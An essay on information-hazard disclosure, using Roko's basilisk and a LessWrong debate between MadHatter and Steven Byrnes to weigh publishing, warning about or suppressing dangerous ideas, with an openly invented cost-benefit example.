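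The idea has frightened some people, but nobody knows how many readers suffered lasting distress. Gwern, a LessWrong user, thought only a few people on the forum took it very seriously. There is little evidence that it captures minds. Most people who hear it are amused or puzzled, and many of them pass it on, so it is a much better example of a self-replicating idea than of a mind-capturing one.

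Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so Roko's argument doesn't count as one if it is false. But it causes fear even if it is false, and anyone deciding whether to publish it should take that into account.

### When is publishing worth it?

Publishing an idea exposes more people to it, but can also help people defend themselves. The net value of publishing is

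V − N × (p × h + f)

Here V is the value of the warning, and N is the number of people who encounter the idea only because of the publication. p is the chance that the idea works, h is the average harm per reader if it works, and f is the average harm from fear, whether or not the idea works.

Suppose someone discovers a text that might talk people into giving away their savings. All the following figures are invented:

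- The text has a 1% chance of working. If it does, one reader in 1,000 loses £20,000, an average of £20 per reader. The expected loss is therefore 20p per reader.
- One reader in 10,000 becomes frightened enough to suffer harm worth £1,000, which adds 10p per reader.
- If the text works, there is a 10% chance that an attacker will find it independently and show it to a million people. The expected loss from this is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 × £20, or £20,000.
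- Publishing the text would expose 100,000 people, but would help defenders prevent half of the attacker's damage.
- A warning that describes the trick without giving the text would expose nobody and be 60% as useful to defenders.
- A public ban would lead 200,000 curious people to look for the text and wouldn't help defenders.

| Choice | Expected harm | Value of the warning | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
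| Delete the text quietly | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Publish the text | £30,000 | £10,000 | −£20,000 |
| Publish only a warning | £0 | £6,000 | +£6,000 |
| Ban the text publicly | £60,000 | £0 | −£60,000 |

Publishing the text becomes better than quietly deleting it when the attacker has more than a 30% chance of finding it anyway, and better than issuing only a warning when that chance exceeds 75%.

If the text frightened nobody, the chance that it works (p) would multiply both the harm and the value of the warning, so it would affect the size of the result but not whether publishing was worthwhile. Publishing would be worthwhile only if it protected more people than it exposed. In this example it exposes 100,000 people and protects the equivalent of 50,000 (half of a million people, times the 10% chance of an attack). Fear makes implausible ideas worse to publish, because it does harm even when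 there is nothing to defend against.

The ban on discussing Roko's argument was hardest to justify in its later years, after RationalWiki had described the argument to the public. By then, a clear refutation could reassure frightened readers while exposing few new people to the argument. Before anyone had heard of it, a warning had little value because nobody needed a defence against it.

The formula fails if someone claims that the possible harm is unlimited, as with endless torture, because any chance above zero then seems to justify suppression. But someone could just as easily imagine that suppressing the idea would stop people from finding a refutation that saves them from the same torture. Invented infinite harms can support either decision, so they shouldn't determine it.

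### Does every hazard have a bottleneck?

Some people think secrecy is rarely necessary. MadHatter (2023), in *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, argued that secrets shared by even a few people eventually get out, and that nothing can be extremely dangerous if everyone knows how it works. On this view, keeping a secret within a small group protects nobody and mainly gives its members an advantage, so someone who knows a dangerous secret that others also know should tell the authorities first and then the public.

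The argument for the second claim is that every dangerous process has a rate-limiting step, its slowest or scarcest part, which governments can regulate. Many people know roughly how to make a fertiliser bomb, but the authorities can watch for suspicious purchases. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs precisely machined equipment, which other countries can try to keep from it. MadHatter therefore thought it "very unlikely" that a technology could both destroy humanity and be impossible to regulate.

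Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that "very unlikely" is not the same as "impossible even in principle". If exceptions are possible, we can't use the general rule to decide whether a particular secret is safe to publish, and we have to examine each case. Byrnes asked about an easy recipe for making a deadly new virus with only widely available equipment. Regulators would then have no scarce ingredient to control.

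MadHatter proposed following computer security, where researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Byrnes imagined giving the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same warning about a recipe for a pandemic. The CDC would answer that it had worked on pandemic defence for decades and wouldn't finish soon, and he saw no reason ever to publish the recipe. MadHatter ended up with a waiting period of 90 days "plus or minus a few decades", which gives up most of the original rule.

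I think Byrnes has the better argument. A company can send every customer a software update, but nobody can do that for human bodies or brains. Even if every secret gets out eventually, keeping one for 20 years gives defenders 20 years to prepare. Another commenter asked what would happen if the ingredients for a terrible weapon were common and essential to everyday life. MadHatter agreed that this would be a counterexample if such a weapon were possible.

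Still, looking for a bottleneck is useful, and where it lies depends on the kind of mind-capturing input. If capture takes weeks of conversation with a chatbot, the companies that run chatbots are an obvious place to regulate, and publicizing the danger helps users and regulators. If a short text is enough, the only bottleneck is finding the text. Publishing it removes that bottleneck, and no regulator could then stop people from saying a three-word phrase aloud.

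Byrnes also distinguished between telling the public that dangerous virus research exists and giving millions of people the ability to do it at home. Most of the benefits MadHatter wanted from openness, such as public pressure and better rules, require only that the public know the research exists.

### Who should decide?

If an idea is considered too dangerous to discuss, outsiders can't check whether the person suppressing it is right. Yudkowsky thought experts should not even explain why a dangerous proposal fails, in case the explanation helps someone fix it. That rule might prevent a disaster, but it would also protect a moderator who had made a mistake or wanted to avoid embarrassment. LessWrong's introduction to information hazards acknowledges that controlling information too tightly has its own dangers.

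Yudkowsky was a poor choice of judge for Roko's post, even if his motives were good. The post used his decision theory to attack his proposed goal for AI, so he was deleting criticism of his own proposal. In 2014, he banned people from a LessWrong Facebook group for comments he considered stupid, some of which mocked the basilisk. One banned member said in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* that he had spent months wondering what he had done wrong.

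Leaving the decision to whoever discovers the idea is also risky. Suppose five people independently discover the same dangerous idea, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is 67% (1 − 0.8^5). This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

Martin Randall, commenting on MadHatter's post, assumed that one person can't reliably tell whether a danger is manageable, and that the authorities able to manage it don't share that person's values. He thought this favoured a responsible disclosure process over telling nobody or everybody. But such a process needs someone to receive the report, and a dangerous argument has no obvious recipient. For a software flaw, the company is easy to identify, and the CDC is a reasonable choice for a virus. MadHatter didn't know which US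 agency was responsible for AI and guessed the National Security Agency.

A forum or research group could appoint a few reviewers in advance and exclude any who wrote the idea or are criticized by it. The reviewers could publish the general type of danger and the reasons for their decision without the details. However, if the idea might capture people who read it, the reviewers' approval is weak evidence that it is safe, because it might have captured them too. At least one person with a veto should therefore see only a description of the idea and of how the other reviewers reacted to it.

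Any ban should also have a review date. LessWrong kept its ban for several years, long after the argument had become available on RationalWiki. With a review every six months, somebody would have had to ask whether the ban was still protecting anyone.
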